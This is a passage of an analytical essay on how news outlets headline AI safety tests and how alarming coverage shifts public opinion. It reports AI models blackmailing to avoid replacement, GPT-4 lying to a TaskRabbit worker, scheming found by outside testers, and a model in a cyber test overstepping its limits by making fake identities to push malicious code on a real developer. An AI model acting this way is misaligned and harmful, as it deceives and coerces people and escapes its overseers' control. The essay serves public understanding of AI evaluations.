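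Fortune's headline, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025), went further and left out that Anthropic had made up both the engineer and the affair. The summary below it mentioned a fictional test, and the story explained that the company was fictional too (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder also described the test as if it were a real event, writing that Claude Opus 4 "blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced".

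The headline of Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) emphasizes ability, but the test was about whether Opus 4 would blackmail someone. Almost any language model is able to write a threatening email. Axios also reported that Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic had placed on the third of its four risk levels, and explained that the rating was largely about nuclear and biological weapons. Readers who remembered only the headline and the rating could easily think the blackmail had led to the rating.

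PC Gamer based its headline on the 84% figure, then said in the article that it "requires context". Without that context, 84% looks like the rate at which Claude blackmails people. Notebookcheck stated the condition, writing that the model blackmailed engineers 84% of the time "when trapped in a self-preservation dilemma", and described the test setup as narrow.

The most informative headline of the group was IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test*, which ended with "Says Anthropic". Readers learned that there had been a test and that Anthropic had reported it. But the quoted words do not appear in Anthropic's account of the blackmail, and the article has the subheading "When Claude Fought Back".

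These editors also chose the same finding, blackmail, from a long list. Anthropic said that many of its most concerning results were about obedience, because early versions of the model would readily help plan terrorist attacks when instructed to. It had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training, and it believed that restoring the data, along with other changes, had largely solved the problem. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, advised against using an early version even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often in some situations. Both results arguably reveal more about how close a developer can come to releasing a worse model, but blackmail made a better story because it had characters, a motive and a secret.

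### A better headline

An accurate headline about the test can still be interesting, such as "In a staged test with no other way out, AI usually tried blackmail". At 13 words, it is shorter than Fortune's headline and two words longer than the BBC's. It keeps the surprising fact that a commercial AI model attempted blackmail, and it includes the two conditions that matter most. It leaves out the instruction about goals and the missing number of runs, which belong in the first paragraph of the article. An editor with less space could use "Cornered in a fictional test, Claude usually tried blackmail", although "cornered" makes the model sound like a frightened animal.

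Either headline would still worry readers, and should. Aengus Lynch, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote at the time that "we see blackmail across all frontier models", whatever goals they had, so a headline that names only Claude makes a general problem look like a fault in one product. Parts of the scenario were also realistic, since businesses do give AI assistants access to email and tell them to pursue goals. The contrived part was threatening the model with replacement, giving it a secret it could use for blackmail, and removing every other response. Anthropic judged that the behaviour did not reflect a tendency present in ordinary use, which is somewhat reassuring, but ordinary use changes as companies give models more to do.

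### Facebook's chatbots and GPT-4's hired helper

In June 2017 Facebook researchers published a study of chatbots that bargained over books, hats and balls. Each item was worth a different number of points to each chatbot. When two chatbots practised on each other, their English turned into repetitive strings of words, because they earned points only for good deals, not for readable sentences. The researchers wanted chatbots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training to keep their language humanlike.

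At the end of July, The Independent reported that Facebook's "robots" had been shut down "after they start talking to each other in their own language". Other outlets wrote that engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage clickbait and pointed out that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI. The reports left out the scoring rule that made the strange language unsurprising. The experiment was not a safety test, and the researchers had not warned of any danger.

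The story about GPT-4 in March 2023 was closer to the truth. OpenAI's technical report described a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, of whether an early version of the model could gather resources and copy itself. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to ask for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Vice's headline was "GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be 'Vision-Impaired' Human".

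The worker was real and GPT-4 did write the lie, but it could not browse the web by itself. Melanie Mitchell pointed out, after reading the testers' fuller account, that a researcher had steered it towards TaskRabbit and carried out the steps it proposed. OpenAI had also reported that the versions tested were ineffective at copying themselves, which was the testers' main question. Vice's readers got a vivid detail from a test whose main result was reassuring. OpenAI is partly to blame, because its brief summary of the episode left out most of the human help.

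### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether new models could carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 its staff set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of those runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person who decides what goes into it, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

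AISI's staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as was usual in such tests, and the public cannot buy the models in that state. The staff had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge wrongly appear impossible to solve within the rules. This mistake does not fully explain what happened, because the model also went outside the test in other runs, where its instructions were correct. No model broke out of its secure environment, since AISI had left the internet open.

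AISI made the incident public in early August. The next day, the trade magazine Infosecurity published *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). The headline was restrained, but it left out that the behaviour had affected people outside the laboratory, a fact that appeared in the summary. TechSpot's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* (2026) mentioned both the test and the "real developers" in its headline. "Went rogue" is loaded and suggests an escape that did not occur, but the headline gave readers more of the important facts.

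When Anthropic and AISI published further investigations on 23 October, The Next Web ran *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). Every word of the headline is true, but it doesn't mention a test, so it reads as though a model in public use had attacked people. Infosecurity's headline left out the real victims instead. "AI in UK safety test targeted real software developers" would have included both the test and the victims in nine words.

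Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) was the least accurate of these headlines. It continued "Even When Tests Flagged the Risk to Real People", which combines two separate events. The attack on the software project took place in July. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later re-created the evaluation in simulation. In those replays, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. This result is disturbing, but the simulation involved no real people. "No mercy" also implies a choice to be cruel, and such human-like language may affect readers, as the next section discusses.

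Some headlines do include the number of runs. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) used a figure from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), or about one run in five. Across all seven models, the rate was ten in 122, or about 8%. Either figure is better than none, but someone who reads "9 of 43" may imagine nine attacks as serious as the one on the software project. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, but most came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

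Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found its justifications invalid, and they recommended that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think its surroundings are fake. Readers therefore have less reason to be reassured by the phrase "in a simulation". There is also a practical reason for concern, because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised (AISI, 2026).

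### Where does exaggeration enter?

Exaggeration that editors add has to be fixed in newsrooms, but if it is already in the announcement, reporters may be passing it on in good faith. Nobody seems to have systematically traced where the exaggeration starts in coverage of AI safety tests, though researchers in Cardiff have done so for health news.

For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the scientific papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper. For example, a press release might state that wine causes a disease when the paper reported only that people who drink more wine are more likely to have it.

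| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The link can also be expressed in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For claims about causes, the odds that a news story was exaggerated were about 4.3 when the press release was too and 0.2 when it was not, a ratio of roughly 20. The ratio was 6.5 for advice and 56 for animal studies.

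Exaggerating did not clearly bring the universities more coverage. Of the press releases that overstated a causal claim, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Sumner and colleagues held the scientists largely responsible for the exaggeration in press releases, since universities seldom issue one without the scientists' approval. The study could not prove that press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because some papers may be easy for anyone who writes about them to overstate.

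The Cardiff group then ran an experiment, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). They worked with nine British press offices on 312 press releases, which led to 2,257 news items. For some releases, chosen at random, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases" when a study had only observed people. For others, they suggested a caveat that the study could not establish a cause. Some releases got both suggestions, and a control group got only a harmless synonym.

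The strongest evidence shows a modest effect. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had set out to adjust the press release's wording, and in 52% when they had not. The main claims in the stories showed no clear difference. Press offices often rejected the suggestions, and many had begun to write cautiously on their own, so the final releases differed little between groups.

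Adams and colleagues therefore also compared the releases by their final wording. News headlines matched the evidence in 60% of cases when the press release's headline did, and in 32% when it did not. When the release included a caveat about causes, 20% of news items carried one, compared with under 1% otherwise. These gaps are much larger, but the groups compared were no longer random, and press offices that accept cautious wording may differ in other ways. Neither method detected a drop in coverage when releases were worded cautiously.

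Press officers can also change their habits. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found that the share of press releases about observational studies that overstated causation fell from 28% in the first half of 2014 to 13% a year later, after a study of health news had attracted wide attention. They warned that this could be a natural fluctuation, since the rate in 2011 was 19%. They also noted that the original study's result about exaggerated advice had not held up in a later sample, probably because such exaggeration is hard to define. The finding about causal claims has held up in several studies.

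### How far does health news resemble AI news?

Most of the details missing from the Opus 4 story were lost after Anthropic released the system card, which described the test conditions. Anthropic's launch announcement promoted the model's coding, and reporters picked out the blackmail themselves. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 was also more careful than the headlines about it. In health news, by contrast, exaggerated stories tend to follow exaggerated press releases. However, OpenAI's brief account of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker did leave out details that reporters needed. These few cases cannot show how often details are lost before or after publication, particularly because the cases are well known for their striking headlines.

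Sumner and colleagues could also compare each press release with a paper that outside scientists had reviewed. Anthropic ran the blackmail test, wrote the system card and sells the model. Comparing a headline with the card can show what an editor added or left out, but not what the company overstated in the card. The health studies share this weakness to a lesser degree, because scientists can also exaggerate in their papers.

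The incentives may differ too. Overstated health news typically gives people advice or raises their hopes of a treatment. A story about an AI model blackmailing someone attracts attention without a press officer's help, so more careful announcements might improve AI headlines less than they seem to improve health headlines.

The finding about caveats probably applies to AI as well, since it concerns how journalists use source material. Four in five news items left out the caveat even when the press release contained it, which is discouraging in one respect. A laboratory should therefore put the condition in the sentence that reporters are most likely to copy. Anthropic did not do this with its most quoted number, 84%. Readers learn only in the next paragraph that the model had just two options. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) did better.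 Its finding is alarming, but the last two words of the title make clear that no real attack took place, and an editor would have to remove them on purpose.

### What reporters can check

In *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) listed mistakes that mislead readers about AI. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* explains that they drew the list from more than 50 articles in major publications. They were mostly concerned with articles that made AI look better than it was, but several of the pitfalls apply equally to articles that make it look more dangerous than it is.

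One mistake is to report a performance figure without explaining how the researchers obtained it. Kapoor and Narayanan's example was a crime-prediction program with "90% accuracy", and the 84% figure for blackmail is as good an example. Another is to mention limitations only near the end. They criticised a CNN story about medical AI that left an expert's main objection, that researchers were testing such systems badly, until the end of the article. A third is to cite a study for something it does not contain. They also cite a New York Times article that used a study as evidence for machine learning in schools, although the study never mentioned machine learning. A reporter can avoid this mistake by reading the relevant passage of the system card, which takes about two minutes for the blackmail test.

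They also warned against treating a company's staff as neutral and repeating its publicity. Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, made the same complaint to Kapoor and two journalists for a later guide. A summary by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, quotes her as saying that reporters "tend to just pick whatever the author or the model producer has said". With safety tests, this can overstate or understate the danger, since a company may be proud of how thoroughly it looks for danger and also keen to reassure customers.

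One item on Kapoor and Narayanan's list, that reporters should not describe AI as acting independently of human supervision, is now out of date. It was sound advice in 2022, when their example was software that marked homework. But in the AISI incident, Mythos 5 took a series of actions that nobody had asked for, and a reporter who followed the advice would have left out the news. Reporters can still describe what the model did without claiming that it felt trapped or wanted revenge.

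A reporter covering a staged test should find out what the testers told the model to do and what else it could have done. The reporter should also ask how many times they ran the test and how many different scenarios they used, because repeating one scenario doesn't show how the model behaves in others. It also matters which safeguards the testers had switched off, whether the public version has them, and how earlier or rival models behaved in the same test. Garance Burke of the Associated Press, who worked on its guidance for covering AI, recommended similarly basic questions to the Reuters Institute, such as how well a system works, where people use it and who makes money from it.

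Reporters should also ask whether anything in the test reached real systems outside it, even if the laboratory seems sure of the answer. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude was told, during an outside partner's evaluation, that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, Claude was connected to the open internet.

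## Do frightening headlines change what readers believe?

Critics of headlines about blackmailing chatbots or text generators "too dangerous to release" usually assume that readers believe such headlines, and researchers have tested this in survey experiments. People who had just read something frightening generally gave more worried answers than people who had not. The differences were mostly modest. Researchers measured them right after the reading, so it is unclear how long they last.

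### Five headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, came closest to testing what happens when someone scrolls past the news. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and the articles' opening lines in the style of The New York Times, then showed five to each participant in three groups. One group saw only headlines about threats to humanity's existence, another only headlines about immediate harms, and the third only headlines about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. Because the headlines shared a style, differences between the groups were more likely to come from the subject than from tone or political slant.

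Hoes and Gilardi ran this experiment three times in 2024 with a total of 10,800 different people, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered the studies, recording their predictions before collecting the data so that they could not quietly drop the ones that failed.

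On a five-point scale, people who had seen the headlines about existential risk rated AI's ability to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher than the control group in the first study, and 0.25 points higher in the third. If everyone who changed their answer moved up one point, a rise of 0.28 would mean that 28 in every 100 people changed theirs. But some people may have moved up two points and others may have moved down. The experiment cannot show which happened, because it compared different groups instead of questioning the same people before and after.

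In the third study, Hoes and Gilardi also asked the question on a ten-point scale, and the result was weaker. The rise was 0.31 points, equivalent to only about 0.14 points on the five-point scale, because the ten-point scale is more than twice as long. It could also easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and even if none of the effects existed, three or four hypotheses would have passed the usual statistical test by luck. They therefore adjusted their P values, which indicate how often chance alone would produce a result at least as large. After the adjustment, the P values were 0.01 or lower for the two five-point results but 0.25 for the ten-point result, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

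The question also mixed up two beliefs by asking how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone may think that AI could destroy humanity but is very unlikely to. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi had a different concern, that respondents might confuse how likely a problem was with how serious it would be, so they added separate questions about each. The increases they report for catastrophe all come from the original question, so the headlines may have persuaded some people that a catastrophe was possible without making them expect one.

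Even with the extra headlines, people remained more concerned about immediate harms than about a catastrophe. In the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than of causing a catastrophe, and more likely to do so within ten years. But they rated the two as about equally significant if they happened. Anyone who took the question literally should have rated human extinction as much worse than biased software, so some participants were probably not picturing extinction.

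### Do warnings of extinction distract from immediate harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk makes people care less about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi attribute a version of it to Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who wrote in Scientific American in 2023 that people should focus on AI's real harms instead of "end-of-humanity hype". If the hypothesis is right, even an accurate headline about extinction could cause harm by drawing attention away from people AI is already hurting.

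The table shows how the headlines about existential risk affected participants' views of immediate harms. Adjusted P values are in brackets, and a dash means the article reports no such result for that study.

| Question about immediate harms | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Can AI cause them? | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
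| How likely are they within ten years? | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| How significant would they be? | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven estimates in the table are positive, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts negative ones. The table makes a large distraction effect unlikely, but it does not show that fear of extinction makes people more worried about everything else, because only one of the six positive estimates is statistically convincing.

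The exception is a 0.42-point fall in how significant people thought immediate harms would be. This is the largest effect in the table, and its adjusted P value is only 0.001 above the usual cut-off, which is no reason to ignore it. A plausible explanation is that losing a job may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

This fall did not appear again in the third study, which was the better test because it had more participants and each of them rated every immediate harm on the researchers' list. Participants in the second study rated only one, chosen at random. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points in the third study, so the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. The third study left out Britain, so it cannot show whether the earlier fall came mainly from British participants.

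Hoes and Gilardi were right to reject the idea that a few headlines about extinction substantially reduce people's concern about immediate harms. Their title, which says such narratives "do not distract", slightly overstates the evidence. In the article, they write more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

Hoes announced the result on social media by saying that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this phrase "beyond obnoxious". But it pointed out that a researcher who talked about existential risk this way was, if anything, biased against the result she found, which makes the result easier to trust.

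The experiments surveyed readers, so they can't show whether editors, politicians or donors have neglected immediate harms, which is often what critics mean by distraction. A person can worry about both extinction and biased software, but newspapers have limited space, parliaments have limited time, and a foundation can't spend the same $1 million on two problems.

Comparing the existential headlines with no headlines at all may also overlook that a newspaper story about extinction could take the place of one about bias. To measure that loss, it is better to compare people who saw the extinction headlines with people who saw headlines about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, but their main argument depends on whether the existential headlines reduced concern, not on how much concern the other headlines would have added.

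### Short texts, pictures and full articles

A single sentence can affect opinion slightly. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment within a nationally representative survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. All participants read a definition of AI. One group then read a sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, a second read one saying that it brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", a third read both sentences in random order, and a fourth read neither.

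The researchers combined three questions about developing, funding and banning AI into a scale of support from 0 to 4. People who read the hopeful sentence scored 2.59 on average, and those who read the frightening one scored 2.41. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, which scored 2.50. The difference between the hopeful and frightening groups was statistically significant but small. A randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the frightening one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the sentences had no effect.

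Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures of an Amazon smart speaker and Apple's Siri logo, of two friendly-looking robots, or of menacing machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves but did in combination with the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the smart speaker and Siri logo with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains with the frightening one. This suggests that a picture of a Terminator may do little harm beside a neutral story but could strengthen an alarming headline. Each of the 16 combinations had only about 120 people, so the exact figures for particular pairs are uncertain.

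Longer texts seem to have more influence. In May 2024, researchers with funding from Georgia State University surveyed 3,165 Americans. Some read a 426-word mock news article about how AI would improve life, and others read a negative 405-word article on the same subjects. For example, the positive article said lessons would be tailored to each pupil, while the negative one said students might no longer learn to write. A control group read only a brief definition of AI.

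Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The negative article lowered their ratings by 0.80 points relative to the control group, and the positive one raised them by 0.40. The negative article also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points, while the positive one increased it by 0.24. On both measures, the negative article had at least twice as large an effect as the positive one.

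Those comparisons with the control group may be somewhat misleading. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page, but they could not apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. The final control group had 1,330 people, and the other two had 829 and 877. If the three groups started out about equal in size, the researchers lost around a third of the readers, and those who remained may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group. Comparing the two groups of readers with each other avoids most of this problem, because the rule applied to both. The gap between them was 1.20 points, which is large for a text that takes about two minutes to read.

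The negative article was mostly about everyday problems such as surveillance, mistakes and weaker schooling, so it is better evidence about the effect of reporting on immediate harms than about the effect of extinction warnings.

### Does it matter if a headline makes AI sound human?

Critics often object to human-like phrases such as "went rogue" or "no mercy". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language affects readers. The researchers gave Americans without a background in computer science seven or eight pages of real articles and company material about either language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix. They had edited each set into two versions. Where one version said that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do",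 the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether it is good for society. Hou and colleagues excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 responses.

The human-like wording made little or no difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, a statistical method that can provide evidence that there is no meaningful effect, rather than merely failing to find one. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. This is a reason to worry less about verbs than about missing facts, such as whether the attack happened in a simulation, although it does not make it accurate to write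 that a model showed no mercy. The texts were fairly calm explanations, however, and nobody has shown that the result also holds for a short headline about an AI attacking people.

Hou and colleagues gave 97 of the 815 people a "Doomsday" packet instead, mainly to check that their method could detect a change of opinion. The packet contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's research on AI models that resort to blackmail in simulated companies. The material included a warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

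This packet lowered people's average rating of AI's effect on society from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, where a lower number is more negative. That drop is equivalent to 40 in every 100 people moving down one step. The packet also lowered their confidence in safety testing, from 2.17 to 1.85. It had no clear effect on whom they blamed for harm or on whether they thought AI would replace workers.

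The fall in the Doomsday group's score on safety testing is probably a stronger result than it looks, because the questions asked after the reading seem to have drawn more confident answers than those asked before it. Hou and colleagues used different questions each time, and the average score rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points in all four other groups.

The same comparison matters for worry about losing control of AI. The Doomsday group's score fell by 0.14 points, a change the researchers classed as inconclusive. But the questions had changed here too, and the other groups' scores fell by 0.29 to 0.75 points. The frightening packet may therefore have kept its readers more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been.

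The researchers also reported that people who had read the Doomsday packet described AI in more human-like terms in a short writing exercise. They called the evidence strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, and under their own rules anything below 3 is inconclusive.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), a German study, found that wording can affect whether people trust a particular AI system. In the first experiment, 862 people read a news article about a study in which a chatbot had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article stressed either progress or risk, and it described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way.

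The main result was that people who read about progress trusted AI more than people who read about the risks, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, but this figure applies only to articles that called the chatbot neither empathetic nor precise. In the same statistical model, the difference shrank to about 0.03 points when the article called the chatbot empathetic, and disappeared when it called it precise. Those descriptions mainly raised trust among people who had read about the risks, so one reassuring detail may have been enough to cancel the effect of a frightening frame. The experiment had no neutral article, so it cannot show whether the story about risk lowered trust or the story about progress raised it.

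In the second experiment, another 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, again stressing either progress or risk, and then used a chatbot to learn about devices that connect brains to computers. Which version they read had no clear direct effect on how much they trusted the chatbot. Silva Luna and colleagues found that the risk version made people more afraid, which lowered trust, but this indirect effect was only about 0.05 points out of seven. Using the chatbot for a few minutes may have given people a better basis for judging it than a news story did. If so, headlines should matter most for systems the public can't try, such as a model that a company withholds as too dangerous.

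### Effects on regulation and on journalism

The negative article in the Georgia State experiment also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation of AI by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, and made them more likely to agree that scientists should understand possible problems before releasing more AI. These effects were smaller than the effect on their expectations of AI, as one might expect, since people can dislike a technology without trusting the government to manage it. The positive article did not reduce support for regulation.

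Good news did reduce support for regulation in a later experiment on a narrower subject. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told a representative sample of 2,142 Americans about either the environmental benefits or the environmental costs of AI. People who read about the benefits also became more optimistic and more supportive of subsidies. Positive coverage can therefore influence opinion on policy too, and a company that wants fewer rules would have reason to prefer it.

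Alarming stories may also reduce readers' trust in journalists. Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025), in *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, expected such stories to increase trust, because people who read about convincing AI fakes would become unsure what to believe and turn to professional reporters, who check their facts. They gave 658 people in the Netherlands either an unrelated article or one of five versions of an article about generative AI and disinformation, ranging from alarmist to reassuring.

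Readers of the negative versions did not become more uncertain about what was true, but they did trust journalism less. Dobber and colleagues suggest that readers applied the warning to all information, including the news. Each version had only about 110 readers on average, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it is right, editors who exaggerate the danger of AI fakes could be reducing trust in the journalism that readers would need to recognise them.

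Some organisations use this kind of research to choose their own messages. The American non-profit FrameWorks Institute tested ways of talking about AI on 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024, in interviews, group discussions and survey experiments. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners and researchers to move away from stories of inevitable harm and to explain how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public. This advice is about how to persuade people, and a message that wins support may not describe the risk accurately.

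### An hour of argument at Harvard

A headline gives a conclusion with almost none of the reasoning behind it. An audience at Harvard University heard the reasoning at length on 11 March 2026, when Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

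*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous survey that audience members answered before and after the event. The survey asked how likely they thought it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

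People who knew little about the subject changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about such arguments, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, and the average rose by 12 percentage points. They also became much more confident in their answers. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, but they acknowledge that two people are weak evidence.

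This was a very unusual audience. Everyone had chosen to attend a talk about a book whose title predicts that everyone will die, and even before it began they put the risk at about ten times the 5% median from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. People answering the Harvard question were told to assume that companies would face little interference, and the researchers were not, which may explain part of the gap. The results include only about half of the roughly 180 attendees, and those who disliked the talk may have been less likely to complete a second survey.

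The two people on stage also wrote the study. Soares has argued publicly for the view the audience moved towards, and he had an interest in showing that his arguments persuade people. This does not make the figures wrong, and the paper acknowledges the problems of self-selection and social pressure. But no comparison group attended a different talk, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from answering the same question again in a room full of worried people.

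The table shows each change as a fraction of the length of its scale, so that the Harvard result can be compared with the earlier experiments. The comparison is rough because the questions and participants differed.

| What people read or heard | What changed | Size of the change | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence (Bingaman and colleagues) | Support for AI | Down 0.09, not significant | 2% |
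| Five headlines (Hoes and Gilardi) | Belief that AI can cause a catastrophe | Up 0.25 to 0.28 | 6 to 7% |
| A 405-word article (Georgia State) | Expected effect of AI on daily life | Down 0.80 | 13% |
| Seven or eight pages (Hou and colleagues) | View of AI's effect on society | Down 0.40 | 10% |
| An hour of discussion (Kestin and Soares) | Estimated chance of a catastrophe | Up 6.4 percentage points | 6% |

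An article or a packet changed people's views more than a sentence or a few headlines did, perhaps because longer texts can give reasons and examples. Many in the audience for the hour at Harvard had heard the arguments before, which may explain why it seems not to fit this pattern. The 12-point rise among the 15 relative newcomers is similar to the effect of the mock news article.

### From one reading to a year of news

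Except in the Harvard survey, participants read randomly assigned texts, so these experiments are good at showing that a text caused a change. They are much less informative about how years of coverage have affected public opinion.

None of the researchers questioned people again after a week or a month. Someone who has just read five headlines about extinction may give a more worried answer only because the idea is fresh in their mind, and the effect might fade within days. Bingaman and colleagues recommended testing how long such effects last and what happens when people encounter the same frame repeatedly.

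Repetition could make small effects larger, but the effects can't simply add up. If every set of five headlines raised someone's belief in a catastrophe by 0.25 points, 16 sets would move them from the bottom of a five-point scale to the top. Regular news readers would have reached the top long ago, and participants in these studies had not. The effects must therefore fade, shrink with repetition, or be offset by other influences. The control groups had also read a lot about AI before taking part. Hoes and Gilardi ran their first study more than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so they measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already seen many, rather than the effect of the first ones.

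News about AI is also mixed. The same website may carry a warning about hackers, an advertisement for a chatbot and a report on a new way of finding tumours. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, people who read both the hopeful and the frightening sentence scored 2.55, close to the control group's 2.50. The two messages may have cancelled out, but the experiment could not confirm this because the score was not clearly different from the scores of people who read only one of the sentences.

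People normally choose what they read. A participant who is paid to read eight pages of warnings will probably finish them, while someone at home may stop at the headline or never see the story. Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test, and the Georgia State researchers excluded those who had skimmed. These exclusions make sense for measuring how a text can affect people who read it, but they exaggerate its effect on a typical audience.

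Surveys that follow people over time can include the news they choose for themselves. In one such project, Brewer (who also worked on the film villain study) and colleagues found that Americans' use of technology news predicted how their support for AI changed. But people who seek out technology news also differ from those who avoid it in many other ways, such as their jobs and how much they use AI, and any of these could explain the change.

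A more convincing experiment would randomly assign people to different news feeds for several weeks and question them again a month later, but it would have to be very large. On a five-point scale where answers typically vary by about one point, researchers need roughly 250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.25. If only a fifth of that shift remained after a month, they would need about 6,400 in each group.

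## Has public fear of AI risen with the coverage?

The headline experiments measured how a single reading changed people's answers a few minutes later. In September 2026, Americans saw weeks of alarming news about AI after researchers and the heads of rival AI companies warned publicly that the technology might kill everyone. Pollsters questioned people during and after the coverage, and a few had asked the same questions months or years earlier. Their results are the best available test of whether public fear rises with alarming news, though they are less clear than many reports suggest.

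### The warnings of September 2026

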